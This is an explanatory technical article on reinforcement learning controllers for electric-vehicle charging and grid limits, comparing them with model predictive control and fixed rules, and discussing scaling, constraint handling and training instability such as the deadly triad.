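# Stability and Safety of Reinforcement Learning in Electric-Vehicle Charging and Grid Control

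## How a learned controller runs a charging fleet, and the limits it must respect

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, usually in a simulator, and adjusting it so that it earns a higher numerical reward. Engineers have proposed such controllers for electricity grid tasks such as scheduling electric-vehicle charging, regulating voltage on local networks and keeping a transmission grid running.

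Cars stay plugged in for much longer than they need to charge. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that weekday sessions in a garage on the Caltech campus lasted about six hours and took about 9 kWh each, which a 6.7 kW charger can deliver in under an hour and a half. A controller can shift charging within the spare hours to use cheap power or reduce the load on a transformer. Electric-vehicle sales passed 20 million in 2025, according to *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026), so there is a lot of charging to shift.

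Nobody writes a learned controller's rules by hand, so the safety question is whether it will keep the equipment within its limits.

### One decision at a charging site

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues simulate a public site with 20 charging ports behind one transformer. They use EV2Gym, an open-source simulator that Orfanoudakis, Diaz-Londono and colleagues presented in *EV2Gym* (2024). The transformer has a limit of 42 kW and also feeds households. Each port can deliver about 11 kW, so four cars charging at full power would exceed the limit. The charge point operator, the company that runs the chargers, has bought its electricity a day ahead and must keep the site's charging close to the purchased profile. Every 15 minutes, its controller sets a charging level for each port.

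Suppose six cars are plugged in at six in the evening. The purchased profile calls for 30 kW, and the households draw 20 kW after subtracting their solar output. That leaves 22 kW of *headroom*, which is the transformer's limit minus all load other than vehicle charging.

The controller receives the time, the purchased power level (the setpoint), the charging power of the previous interval, the most that the connected cars could absorb, and the transformer's power limit and household load. The limit can drop during a demand-response event, when the site must temporarily cut its load; in the simulated days it fell as low as 20.4 kW. For each port, the controller also receives the energy delivered since plug-in, the time since plug-in, and a status: empty, charging, or connected but drawing nothing. The simulator supplies the exact household load for the coming interval, which a real site would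 have to estimate.

The list does not include departure times, battery levels, battery sizes or the next arrivals. Much of this information is missing because the charging cable does not carry it. Practically all cars support a basic link called IEC 61851, which *Security of EV-Charging Protocols* (2022) describes as a simple pulsed signal that carries only what charging technically requires. Lee and colleagues found at Caltech that the North American counterpart, J1772, gives the charger no way to read the battery level. Even the "drawing nothing" status is ambiguous on a real site, because it can mean either that the battery is full or that the car has paused charging.

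A newer standard, ISO 15118, carries far more information. It lets the car and charger negotiate a schedule based on grid constraints, user preferences and the state of the vehicle, according to *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026). *Quantifying Realizable Flexibility Limits in Fast and Ultra-Fast EV Charging* (2026) explains that in direct-current fast charging, the car reports its battery limits and its battery management system governs how the power changes over time. The EU requires the standard for new and upgraded public chargers from 2026, and its later part, ISO 15118-20, for public and private chargers from January 2027, according to *Clarifying ISO 15118 Implementation under AFIR Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/656* (2026), by the charging-industry association CharIN. The lack of battery-level data may therefore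 be temporary. Departure times are harder to obtain because they have to come from the driver. Lee and colleagues collected them through a phone app and report that the entries can be highly inaccurate.

For each port, the controller sends a number between 0 and 1, which sets the maximum current the car may draw as a fraction of what the port can supply. A car draws less than this if its own charger is smaller or its battery is nearly full. Real chargers accept fewer current settings than the simulated ones. J1772 allows no current between 0 and 6 amperes, and some of the Caltech chargers accept only five levels. The hardware at the simulated site enforces the current limits of each port and station, but not the transformer's limit.

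If the controller follows the purchased profile exactly, the cars draw 30 kW and the transformer carries 50 kW, which is 8 kW over its limit. Over a quarter of an hour, that adds up to 2 kWh of overload. During that time the batteries charge, one car leaves, another arrives, and the household load changes. At 6:15 the controller receives new measurements.

### The same decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

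The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the battery levels and departure times that the operator can't measure. The *observation* is the measured part, though many papers loosely call that the state too. The *action* is the list of 20 numbers. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The *reward* scores each interval, here as minus the square of the gap between the charging power and its target. The target is the setpoint or the most the cars can absorb, whichever is lower. Drawing 27 kW against a target of 30 kW gives a reward of −9. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that combines states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

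Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Gabriele, Pavirani and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting what Matters*, use $\gamma = 0.99$. With 15-minute steps, that value would give a reward 24 hours away about 38 percent of its full weight. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues don't discount at all, which works because their episodes end after one day.

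The *value function* estimates the total future reward from a situation. In its most used form, the Q-function, it rates an action $a$ taken in a state $s$, and it satisfies a recursive equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s', \pi(s'))\big],$$

with $s'$ the next state. The value of charging a car now is the reward for this interval plus the discounted value of wherever that leads. This matters because the consequences come late. Gabriele and colleagues train a controller that pays for each kWh at the current price and takes a penalty if a car leaves without a full charge. Leaving the car idle at six o'clock costs nothing at six o'clock. The penalty arrives when the driver unplugs, and a good value function charges it to the earlier choice.

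Learning methods differ in which of these objects they adjust. DQN (deep Q-network), a value-based method, trains a network to predict $Q$ for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, adjusts the policy directly in small steps, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Actor-critic methods train a critic to estimate $Q$ and adjust the policy, called the actor, towards commands with higher estimates. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the basic version for continuous commands such as charging currents. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices to keep it exploring.

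### The grid's limits and how fast they break

| Limit | What a breach does | Timescale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer rating | Heats the windings and oil, ages the insulation | Minutes to hours |
| Line and cable ratings | Heats the conductor; overhead lines sag | Minutes; protection disconnects a severe overcurrent within seconds or less |
| Voltage, within about 5% of nominal | Equipment malfunctions or disconnects | Well under a second after the load changes |
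| Frequency, near 50 or 60 Hz | Generators and loads disconnect automatically | Seconds after supply and demand diverge |

A controller that acts every 15 minutes can protect the transformer. Loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how hot the unit already is. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues do not model temperature, so their overload figure in kWh is only a proxy for thermal stress.

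Voltage, by contrast, changes as soon as the cars start drawing current. On a 400-volt supply, the allowed band is 5 percent either way, from 380 to 420 volts. Charging lowers the voltage, most of all at the far end of a long line, while solar panels and cars that feed power back raise it. A slow controller can't react in time, so it has to choose commands that keep the voltage within the band from the start. Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging*, train a TD3 controller to do this. Its reward falls in proportion to how far the voltage at each connection point strays outside the band, and a power-flow model calculates these voltages during training. They assume the operator knows both battery levels and departure times, which makes it better informed than the operator at the 20-port site.

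A controller that acts every 15 minutes is too slow to regulate grid frequency. Fast automatic controls on generators and batteries do that. One car park is far too small to disturb the frequency, but many chargers switching at the same time might.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constraints that must hold at every instant from constraints on a sum or average over time. It places most grid limits in the first class, though it accepts that an average can be enough for certain voltage or line limits. Much of the difficulty in making RL safe arises because it handles constraints on averages much more naturally than constraints that must hold at every instant.

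### Two meanings of stability

"Stable" results in a paper can refer to either of two properties. *Training stability* means that the learning process converges and that repeated runs give similar controllers. *Closed-loop stability* means that the grid and the attached controller together return to normal after a disturbance, such as a fault or the loss of a generator.

Training can fail even when the grid remains stable. Gabriele and colleagues trained their controller four times on the same charging sessions from a hospital car park. Without any information on departures, it left an average of 14.7 percent of the requested energy undelivered, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points across the four runs. An operator who trained it only once would have had little idea whether the resulting controller was good or bad. But none of the four could have started an oscillation on the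 grid, because their inputs were the price, the time and the energy still owed to the car, and included no measurement of their effect on the grid.

Stable training can also produce an unstable control loop. Suppose a controller adjusts the charging power at each step to correct the voltage it has just measured. In the simulator, the best policy is to cancel the whole error in one step, and every training run converges to it. On the real line, at the far end of a rural network, voltage responds two and a half times as strongly to the same change in power. A voltage 1 percent too low then becomes 1.5 percent too high, then 2.25 percent too low, and so on until some limit or protective device intervenes.

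A controller can train repeatably and still provide poor service. In one variant of the hospital study, the departure forecaster learned first from real session lengths, then only from feedback on the controller's decisions while the controller trained. That variant had a spread of just 1.3 points but left 24.9 percent of the energy undelivered.

### From penalties to constraints

The simplest way to make a learner respect a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward, but a penalty that is too small may not enforce the limit. In one test of the simulator, Orfanoudakis and colleagues trained learners to run ten two-way chargers at a workplace, where cars could sell energy back to the grid. The reward was the profit minus penalties for transformer overload and for badly served drivers. The drivers' penalty was $100\,e^{-10u}$, where $u$ is the share of its target charge that a car has when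 it leaves. The TD3 learner made the highest profit of any method tested, about €31 per simulated day, but cars left with only 38 percent of their target charge on average. The penalty is 100 points for an empty car and about 2 for a car at 38 percent, so the reward gave the learner little reason to charge cars further.

A *constrained MDP* takes the limits out of the reward and states them separately. It asks for the policy that maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to

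$$G_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for each constraint } i,$$

where $G_i$ is an expected cost and $d_i$ the most that the operator will accept. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use two constraints at the 20-port site: expected overload must be zero, and cars must leave with at least 95 percent of their expected charge on average. The average can hide individual drivers. If 18 of 20 cars leave full and two leave half full, the site passes.

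A *Lagrange multiplier* turns each constraint into a penalty per unit of violation, which training raises while violations continue. At six o'clock in the example, with a penalty of 32 points per kWh of overload, the best choice would still be 26 kW, which is 4 kW above the headroom. The penalty would have to be at least 64 points per kWh for the best choice to be 22 kW.

Su and colleagues note that the Lagrangian approach, which penalizes constraint violations, can't guarantee that a policy strictly satisfies the constraints and may oscillate near their boundaries. The zero-overload constraint requires average overload to be zero, and since overload can't be negative, this means no interval may have any. In practice a trained network meets the constraint only approximately, and Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues say that theirs comes with no guarantee for any particular interval.

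### The alternatives: fixed rules and model predictive control

Many sites can use a fixed rule instead of a learned controller. The simplest rule charges every car at full power as soon as it plugs in. Another starts charging each car as late as possible while still reaching its target charge. Round-Robin charges the cars in turn, limiting how many charge at once to what the purchased profile allows.

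RL does far better than the simplest charging rule. In a simulated workplace with 25 ports and one transformer, Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, measured up to 1,093 kWh of overload under immediate full-power charging and less than 7 kWh under a SAC controller. But almost any controller would beat that rule, because it ignores the transformer. Round-Robin is a stronger baseline. In the 2024 EV2Gym test with 20 chargers, it missed the purchased profile by 57 kWh per simulated day, compared with 213 to 295 kWh for six RL methods and 46 kWh for a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the day. The RL methods were standard library versions, and Orfanoudakis and colleagues expect Round-Robin to struggle as sites grow and constraints multiply, so the result is evidence against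 careless use of RL more than against RL itself.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the strongest established alternative. It uses an explicit model of the site to compute the best charging plan for the next several hours, carries out only the first step, measures what happened and plans again. Lee and colleagues have run it at Caltech since 2016, and by 2020 it was also running at more than 100 other American sites. Their system replans whenever a car arrives or leaves, a driver changes a request, or about five minutes have passed. The optimisation treats the transformer limits as constraints that every plan must satisfy, so a 150 kW transformer can serve 54 chargers that could together demand 362 kW.

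The strongest argument for RL over MPC is that MPC normally needs a departure time for each car. In the 20-charger test, MPC couldn't run because the operator didn't know when cars would leave. A trained policy needs only the measurements it was designed to use, because its training already included thousands of simulated departures.

Without departure forecasts, a controller that waits for cheap power can leave cars undercharged. The hospital controller left 14.7 percent of the energy undelivered without a forecast, 7.3 percent with a conventional departure forecast, and 0.6 percent with the true departure times. Without a forecast, it cut the electricity bill from €168 to €61 over 120 sessions, but penalties for undercharged cars offset nearly all of the saving, and its total score was barely better than that of immediate charging. In one session, the conventional forecast predicted that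 a car would stay until 12:05, but the car left at about 11:20 without a full charge.

MPC can also handle uncertain departures. *A Deployable Online Optimization Framework for EV Smart Charging* (2022) describes an MPC-like scheme that generates several possible departure times for each car and optimises across all of them. RL still has an information advantage, but it is smaller than it would be if MPC needed exact departure times, as is usually claimed.

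The other argument for learned controllers is speed. The controller of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues sets 600 ports in 2.3 milliseconds on one thread of a laptop processor. In the EV2Gym test with ten two-way chargers, MPC took about 108 seconds per simulated day, while the learned controllers took roughly a tenth of a second. But each day has 85 decisions, so MPC needed only about 1.3 seconds for each, and it has 15 minutes. The optimisation is much easier for one-way charging. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues computed the best schedule for a whole day at 600 ports, with every arrival and departure known, in 0.18 seconds on average. Millisecond decisions matter for very large fleets, for two-way charging with its on-off choices, and for control at intervals much shorter than 15 minutes.

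The main argument against RL is that it doesn't guarantee that charging will stay within the limits. An optimiser checks its plan against them before issuing a command, while a neural network outputs commands without that check. MPC's guarantee depends on its model and forecasts. In the same two-way test, MPC overloaded the transformer by an average of 183 kWh per simulated day, compared with 138 kWh for immediate charging and 4 kWh for an optimiser with perfect knowledge. Noisy forecasts of household load and solar output probably contributed. Still, an engineer can find and fix a wrong forecast more easily than a fault in a network of 100,000 parameters.

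A filter can also give a simple rule the same guarantee. At the 20-port site, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues gave Round-Robin a filter that scales the commands down whenever they exceed the headroom, and overload fell to zero. The filtered rule missed the purchased profile by 102 kWh a day, against 122 for the learned controller without a filter, and cars left with 97.1 percent of their expected charge instead of 98.5.

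## Coordinating a group of chargers: how the number of choices grows

A controller for a single charger has few choices. Suppose the charger has five power levels, and the controller distinguishes ten battery levels and ten possible times to departure. That makes 100 states with five actions each, so a table of 500 numbers can hold the estimated value of every action in every state. *Tabular Q-learning* fills in this table by trial and error. It provably converges to the correct values if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate.

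A table for two chargers needs 250,000 entries, and a table for three needs 125 million. The chargers share a transformer, so the right power for one car depends on what the others draw. Separate tables for ten chargers would need only 5,000 entries in total, but they would not account for this dependence. A joint table would have to cover $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, actions in each of $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ states.

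The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the *curse of dimensionality* in the 1950s. It also affects controllers that reconfigure transmission grids, because they can combine switches at many substations. The table below gives the counts for charging sites with a car at every port. The last column assumes that the controller records only how many cars are in each of the 100 conditions, not which ones.

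| Chargers | Joint actions | States, tracking each car | States, counting cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | $10^{20}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 50 | $9 \times 10^{34}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{40}$ |
| 600 | $10^{419}$ | $10^{1200}$ | $10^{122}$ |

Each additional input multiplies the number of states. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2025) lists grid constraints, renewable integration, user variability and dynamic pricing among the things that make charging stations harder to run. Adding a price input with ten levels would turn $10^{20}$ states into $10^{21}$.

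Q-learning is still proposed for larger problems, as in *An Anomaly-Aware, Q-Learning Framework* (Hossen, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to scheduling across several stations. But a plain table could cover that many chargers only if it described each station in a few coarse categories.

The number of combinations matters for a learner that has to discover the value of each one from experience. An optimiser has as many to choose from, but it can exploit the simple mathematical form of the costs and limits. With 600 ports, the optimiser that Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues used found the best schedule for a whole day in a fraction of a second.

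### Grouping cars by urgency

Early work on RL for charging mostly avoided joint control. According to *Definition and evaluation of model-free coordination of electrical vehicle charging* (Sadeghianpourhamami, Deleu and Develder, 2018), it either controlled one car or learned only the total power of a group, which a hand-written priority rule then divided among the cars. The researchers wanted the learner to make the whole decision in one step. They treated two cars as interchangeable if they had the same time to departure and the same charging time still needed, which works if all cars charge at the same power.

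Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the day into 12 slots of two hours. For each car, count the slots until it leaves and the slots of full-power charging it still needs.
2. Place the cars on a 12 by 12 grid, with one axis for each of these numbers. Record how many cars are in each cell, as a share of the number of stations.
3. Subtract the charging time needed from the time to departure. The result is the car's *slack*, the number of slots it can spend waiting. Cars with equal slack lie on the same diagonal of the grid.
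4. For each diagonal, choose what fraction of the cars to charge at full power during the next slot. The others wait.

A car's slack stays the same while it charges and falls by one for each slot it waits. Once the slack reaches zero, the car has to charge until it leaves. In the paper's example, one car leaves in three slots and needs two slots of charging, while another leaves in two and needs one. Both have a slack of one, so the controller only chooses how many to charge, which gives it three options (none, one or both) instead of four.

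The grid is the same size for ten stations as for fifty. The number of actions also falls, by an amount that depends on how the cars are grouped. Switching 50 cars on or off individually gives $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations. If the cars fall into ten groups of five, there are six choices for each group (charge none, one, and so on up to five), which makes $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations. If all the cars are in one group, there are only 51 choices.

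Sadeghianpourhamami and colleagues describe the remaining growth as exponential. The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of groups, but for a fixed number of groups it grows only polynomially with the number of cars. Grouping therefore helps at a large site but may not at a small one. Ten cars that all have different slack still allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, actions, as many as without grouping.

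The researchers chose two-hour slots to keep the number of actions manageable. Fifteen-minute slots would create 96 possible groups, and each of 50 cars could end up in a group of its own. But a controller that acts every two hours can't respond when household load rises in between, so it is too slow to protect a transformer closely.

### Why the learner still needs a neural network

Counting cars instead of tracking each one cuts the number of states in the ten-car example from $10^{20}$ to about $4 \times 10^{13}$, a factor of more than two million, but that is still far too many for a table. On the Ghent grid, only 78 of the 144 cells hold cars that can still finish in time. Ten stations, any of which may be empty, allow about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ arrangements of cars over those cells, and fifty stations allow about $10^{36}$.

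The largest training set for ten stations held roughly 16 million transitions from one state to the next. It covered nine months, with 5,000 randomly controlled versions of each day and 12 decisions per version. The learner therefore needs *function approximation*. A neural network with about 28,500 adjustable parameters estimates the value of a state and action missing from the data, based on similar ones that are in it. This is more feasible than the counts suggest, because most arrangements never occur on a real day and small differences between arrangements usually have small effects.

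Sadeghianpourhamami and colleagues trained the network with a method called fitted Q-iteration. It works with costs, so lower values are better. The first pass teaches the network the immediate cost of each recorded action. Every later pass $N$ trains it towards a new target,

$$Q_N(s,u) = C(s,u,s') + \min_{u'} Q_{N-1}(s',u'),$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost of taking action $u$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. After 12 passes the estimate covers the whole day. The minimum in this formula is where the number of actions hurts, because the computer has to evaluate the previous network for every action available in the next state.

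The cost in each time slot is the square of the number of cars charging, plus a penalty for any car that can no longer finish charging. Squaring favors a flat load, because charging ten cars in one slot gives a cost of 100, while charging five in each of two slots gives a total of 50. The penalty is large enough that one unfinished car adds more to the cost than charging every car at once.

### What the Ghent controller achieved

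The data came from ElaadNL, a Dutch organisation that has recorded sessions at more than 2,500 public charging stations. Sadeghianpourhamami and colleagues used the 2015 sessions at the ten and the fifty busiest stations and tested on the last three months of the year. They compared the controller with immediate charging and with the best schedule an optimiser could find if it knew every session in advance.

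The learned controller reduced the cost by 39 percent compared with immediate charging at ten stations and by 30.4 percent at fifty. The paper reports that the controller's cost was 13 percent above that of the perfect schedule at ten stations and 15.6 percent above it at fifty. The 13 percent figure looks too low, because the paper also reports that the perfect schedule saved 52 percent over immediate charging. If that is right, the controller's cost at ten stations was about 27 percent above the best possible.

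Training took about 3 hours for ten stations and 48 hours for fifty, so five times as many stations took about sixteen times as long. Results also varied more between runs with fifty stations. The researchers suspect that random sampling missed crucial parts of the larger space. They saw a related effect over the year, when the controller had the most trouble matching the optimum on days when the best plan delayed charging for a long time. Such days were scarce in the training data, and random actions seldom produced long delays.

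Because the grid stores shares rather than absolute numbers, a controller trained on ten stations can run a larger group without retraining. The cost relative to the optimum rose most when the group doubled, then only slightly as it grew to ten times its original size. This was an easy test because the researchers created the larger groups by copying the same sessions, whereas real additional stations would bring different drivers.

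The approach also needs the departure time and remaining charging time of every connected car, which many operators don't have, including the operator of the 20-port site in the previous section. It includes no transformer limit. A flatter load makes overload less likely, but nothing keeps the load below a set number of kilowatts.

Lahariya, Sadeghianpourhamami and Develder (2022), in *Computationally efficient joint coordination of multiple electric vehicle charging points*, replaced the grid with a count of the cars at each amount of slack, which shortens the description from 144 numbers to 12. Performance at ten stations stayed about the same, and training took up to 30 percent less time. That reduction is relative to a version that used the full grid and also encoded its actions differently, so the shorter description may not account for all of it.

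Lahariya and colleagues also changed the penalty from the square of the load to its distance from the load that a perfect schedule would have produced the previous day, which an optimiser can compute once that day is over. The learner then needed three or four passes instead of eight to ten. The method works because one weekday's charging resembles the next, and it relies on the optimiser again for much of the hard work.

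This paper also added a better baseline, a simple rule that spreads each car's charging evenly over its stay. The best learned controllers improved load flattening by 20 to 30 percent over that rule, and by 40 to 50 percent over immediate charging. The comparison with the simple rule is the better measure of the value of learning.

### Learning only the total

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Efficient Representation for Electric Vehicle Charging Station Operations using Reinforcement Learning*, return to the older approach of splitting the decision between a learned policy and a fixed rule. The policy chooses how many cars to charge, and the rule gives the power to the cars with the least slack. The policy receives the electricity price and the number of cars at each of 13 slack levels. On five test days, with Texas prices and arrivals from a Californian station, it lowered the charging bill by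 about 4 percent compared with an earlier method that used the same rule but a cruder approximation of the value function.

It seems doubtful that, as Kwon and Zhu argue, nothing is lost by counting cars according to slack and the best policy for the counts is also the best for the full problem.

 

The argument works only if the counts also determine when cars finish and leave, which they don't. A car with no slack that needs one more slot of charging is counted the same as one that needs five, though the first will add one slot of load and the second five. Lahariya and colleagues describe the same kind of summary as partially observable, which seems right. The missing information may matter little in practice, since their controller did about as well without it.

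The rule for dividing the power can also fail. Serving the car with the least slack first can leave a car short even when another division of the same totals would fill every car on time, contrary to what Kwon and Zhu state. Suppose car A needs three slots of charging and leaves in five, while car B needs one and leaves in two. The totals allow one car to charge in the first slot, two in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. Charging A in the first three slots and B in the second fills both. The rule instead charges B first, because B has one slot of slack and A has two. Only A can then use the power in the second slot, and it ends up one slot short. A controller that keeps monitoring the cars can make up the shortfall by buying more power later, perhaps at a worse price.

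The Ghent summaries and the single total also leave out where the chargers are. This is harmless when the only limit is a transformer that all the chargers share. But when chargers are on different cables, or voltage drops more at one end of a line, the same total can be safe or unsafe depending on which cars receive it.

### Deciding for one vehicle at a time

Another remedy gives every charger or vehicle a copy of the same small network. The number of parameters then stays fixed as the fleet grows, and each copy controls only its own charger or vehicle. Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, object that copies acting independently ignore the combined effect of their choices. With 22 kW of headroom and six waiting cars, each copy might start charging its car at 11 kW because there is room for one more. Together,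 the six cars would draw 66 kW. Sharing weights doesn't prevent this, but the copies can avoid it if they also exchange information or receive a common signal.

Dai and colleagues make the decisions in sequence instead. Their controller, Atomic-PPO, runs a simulated fleet of 300 electric robotaxis in Manhattan. Every five minutes it assigns each vehicle a task in turn: serve a trip, move to another region, charge, or carry on. It updates the state after each assignment, so the next choice takes the earlier ones into account. With ten chargers, the same method would make ten successive choices among five levels, and all 9.8 million combinations would remain possible.

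The drawback is a longer chain of decisions. A simulated day has 288 time steps and 86,400 assignments, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of them led to a good result. Dai and colleagues also compress the state. They group the fleet's batteries by charge level into three bands, the highest covering 40 to 100 percent, and count trip requests by origin and by destination without recording how they pair up.

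Atomic-PPO still earned 91 percent of a theoretical upper bound on revenue, after two to three hours of training on 30 processors. A rule that picks whichever of the two nearest vehicles has more charge earned 71 percent. In that test every region had 300 fast chargers, so vehicles never competed for one. With only ten chargers, one per region, daily earnings fell from $390,000 to $250,000, while 15 chargers concentrated in Midtown brought them back up to $380,000. The simulation is evidence that sequential decisions scale, but it has no transformer or voltage limits, so it provides little evidence about whether they keep a grid safe.

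### Whether faster simulation solves the problem

A faster simulator can supply the extra experience that learners may need. *Chargax* (Ponse, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) presents a charging simulator that runs entirely on a graphics processor. In its timing tests, training PPO for 100,000 steps across 16 parallel simulations took 0.65 seconds, compared with 87 seconds in EV2Gym and about half an hour in SustainGym, another charging simulator. The speed-up ranged from 134 to 2,820 times, though the simulators model somewhat different things and the researchers call the comparison rough.

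This speed-up barely helps a learner that fills in a table. Visiting each of the $10^{20}$ states of the ten-charger example once would take about 20 million years at the Chargax rate, down from nearly 3 billion with EV2Gym. Each additional charger makes the table 500 times larger, so a thousandfold speed-up would let the learner handle roughly one more charger in the same time.

A neural network that generalises benefits much more from fast simulation. Ponse and colleagues trained PPO on a 16-charger station for 10 million steps, and it earned more than charging every car at the maximum rate. Fast simulation also makes it quick to repeat training and see how much the results vary. It helps with rare events too, because with 15-minute steps, a situation that arises once in 10,000 days would come up about every six seconds of training, if the simulator can produce it.

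That condition is serious because a faster simulator generates more days from the same records of drivers and prices, and those records may be a poor guide. Ponse and colleagues tested controllers on Dutch electricity prices from 2022, a year of sharp price rises. Controllers trained on 2021 or 2023 prices earned more than those trained on 2022 prices, and it is not clear that more training steps would have changed this.

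Chargax also simplifies the electrical network, the part of the problem that matters most for safety. It models the station in isolation, without a transformer shared with other users. When the requested currents exceed a limit inside the station, the simulator scales them down before they take effect. Unless the user adds a penalty for such requests, a controller can train for millions of steps without encountering an overload or any incentive to avoid one.

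## Training a charging controller: why learning can diverge or vary between runs

Fast simulators make it easy to train the same controller many times, and the resulting controllers often differ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging using Dueling Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2021) examined this variation for one fleet by training 20 agents with each of two learning methods and comparing their scores. Each agent controls the whole fleet, so the 20 agents trained with each method are repeats of the same training.

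### Twenty agents of each kind for one fleet

The simulated fleet has 100 cars, each drawing either 3 kW or nothing. Every hour from early morning to evening, the agent chooses the fleet's total power from 11 levels between 0 and 300 kW, and a fixed priority rule divides it among the cars. The agent receives the hour and the fleet's total stored energy, now and in the previous two hours. It doesn't receive departure times, but the priority rule uses them. A car overrides the agent if it would otherwise leave with less than 75 percent of the energy it needs.

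Both methods use fitted Q-iteration, like the Ghent controllers in the previous section. They differ in the model that estimates the cost $Q(x,u)$ of choosing power level $u$ in state $x$.

A *dueling network* splits the estimate into two parts,

$$Q(x,u) = V(x) + \big(A(x,u) - \min_{u'} A(x,u')\big),$$

where $V$ is the cost of being in the state at all and $A$ compares the power levels. The split had helped agents that play Atari games, where many actions are about equally good. The other model, *Extra-Trees*, is a set of 50 decision trees. Each tree divides the possible inputs into regions at partly random thresholds and predicts the average of the training values in each region.

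Training lasted 100 simulated days. Each agent began with random choices and gradually relied more on its own estimates. Gokhale and colleagues then tested it on three further days. A score of 0 meant no better than immediate charging, and 1 meant as good as an optimiser given all the information in advance.

The abstract reports cost reductions of 70 to 80 percent compared with immediate charging. The detailed results show savings of 60 percent when the goal was a low electricity bill and more than 80 percent when it was to use local solar power. Both figures come from the best of the 20 agents on each test day. The 60 percent is an average of three daily percentages. One of these is 116 percent, because prices fell below zero that day and the fleet earned money by charging. On the other two days, the best network agents saved 32 and 34 percent. The total bill for the three days was 44 percent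 lower with the networks and 42 percent lower with the trees.

The typical agent matters more to an operator than the best one. With the low-bill goal, the tree agents had a higher median score than the dueling-network agents on all three days, and their scores varied little on two of them. The dueling-network agents varied more, though the paper shows the spread only in box plots, without numbers. Ordinary networks did much worse than either. The best dueling-network agent still beat the best tree agent on two of the three days (0.81 to 0.73 and 0.69 to 0.65), so reporting only the best agents could easily have made networks look like the better choice.

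The comparison somewhat favors the trees, because it tests an average of 50 models against a single network. Judging by its layer sizes, that network had roughly 20,000 weights to learn from about 1,600 hourly transitions. Averaging several networks would probably have narrowed the gap.

### How an estimate can run away

The worst form of training instability is *divergence*, in which the value estimates grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a two-state example from John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. In a charging version of the example, a site goes from one waiting car to two and then stays at two. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner estimates each state's value as a single weight $w$ times the number of waiting cars, which gives $w$ for the first state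 and $2w$ for the second, so both estimates are exactly right when $w = 0$.

Suppose the learner starts at $w = 1$ and updates only at the first state. It moves its estimate there towards the reward (zero) plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$w \leftarrow w + a(2\gamma w - w).$$

With a step size $a = 0.1$ and a discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so the weight grows about 107-fold after 50 updates. Both estimates depend on this weight, so each update that raises the first estimate towards the second raises the second by twice as much.

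Three things together cause this, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the combination the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of them stops the growth in this example:

- **Bootstrapping** means learning from one's own estimates. If the learner instead used the total reward it actually observed, which is zero, each update would multiply the weight by 0.9, and after 50 updates it would be about 0.005.
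- **Function approximation** means that states share weights. In a table, the first entry would rise to 0.99 times the second and stop, because changing one entry leaves the other alone.
- **Off-policy data** come from a different mix of situations than the policy being evaluated would produce. A site that followed the example's own dynamics would spend most of its time in the second state, where each update multiplies the weight by 0.996. Twenty-four of those updates outweigh one at the first state.

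The general rule in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that any two of the three are safe together, seems too broad for neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, limits the guarantee for bootstrapping with on-policy data to linear approximation, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. It attributes the instability to the lack of a fixed objective, because the learner is reducing an error whose definition changes as it learns.

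DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC normally combine all three ingredients. They store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and keep learning from them long after the policy that produced them has changed. PPO learns from recent data collected by its own policy, so it largely avoids off-policy learning.

In their study of the 100-car fleet, Gokhale and colleagues avoid this kind of runaway in another way, by fitting a separate Q-function for each hour, starting with the last. The last one learns only from observed costs, and each earlier one learns from a function that is already finished, so none is trained on its own estimates. Errors can still pass backwards from evening to morning, but only within a day of 16 steps. The spread among their network agents therefore has to come from other sources, such as random starting weights, small fitting errors, and the different data each agent collected.

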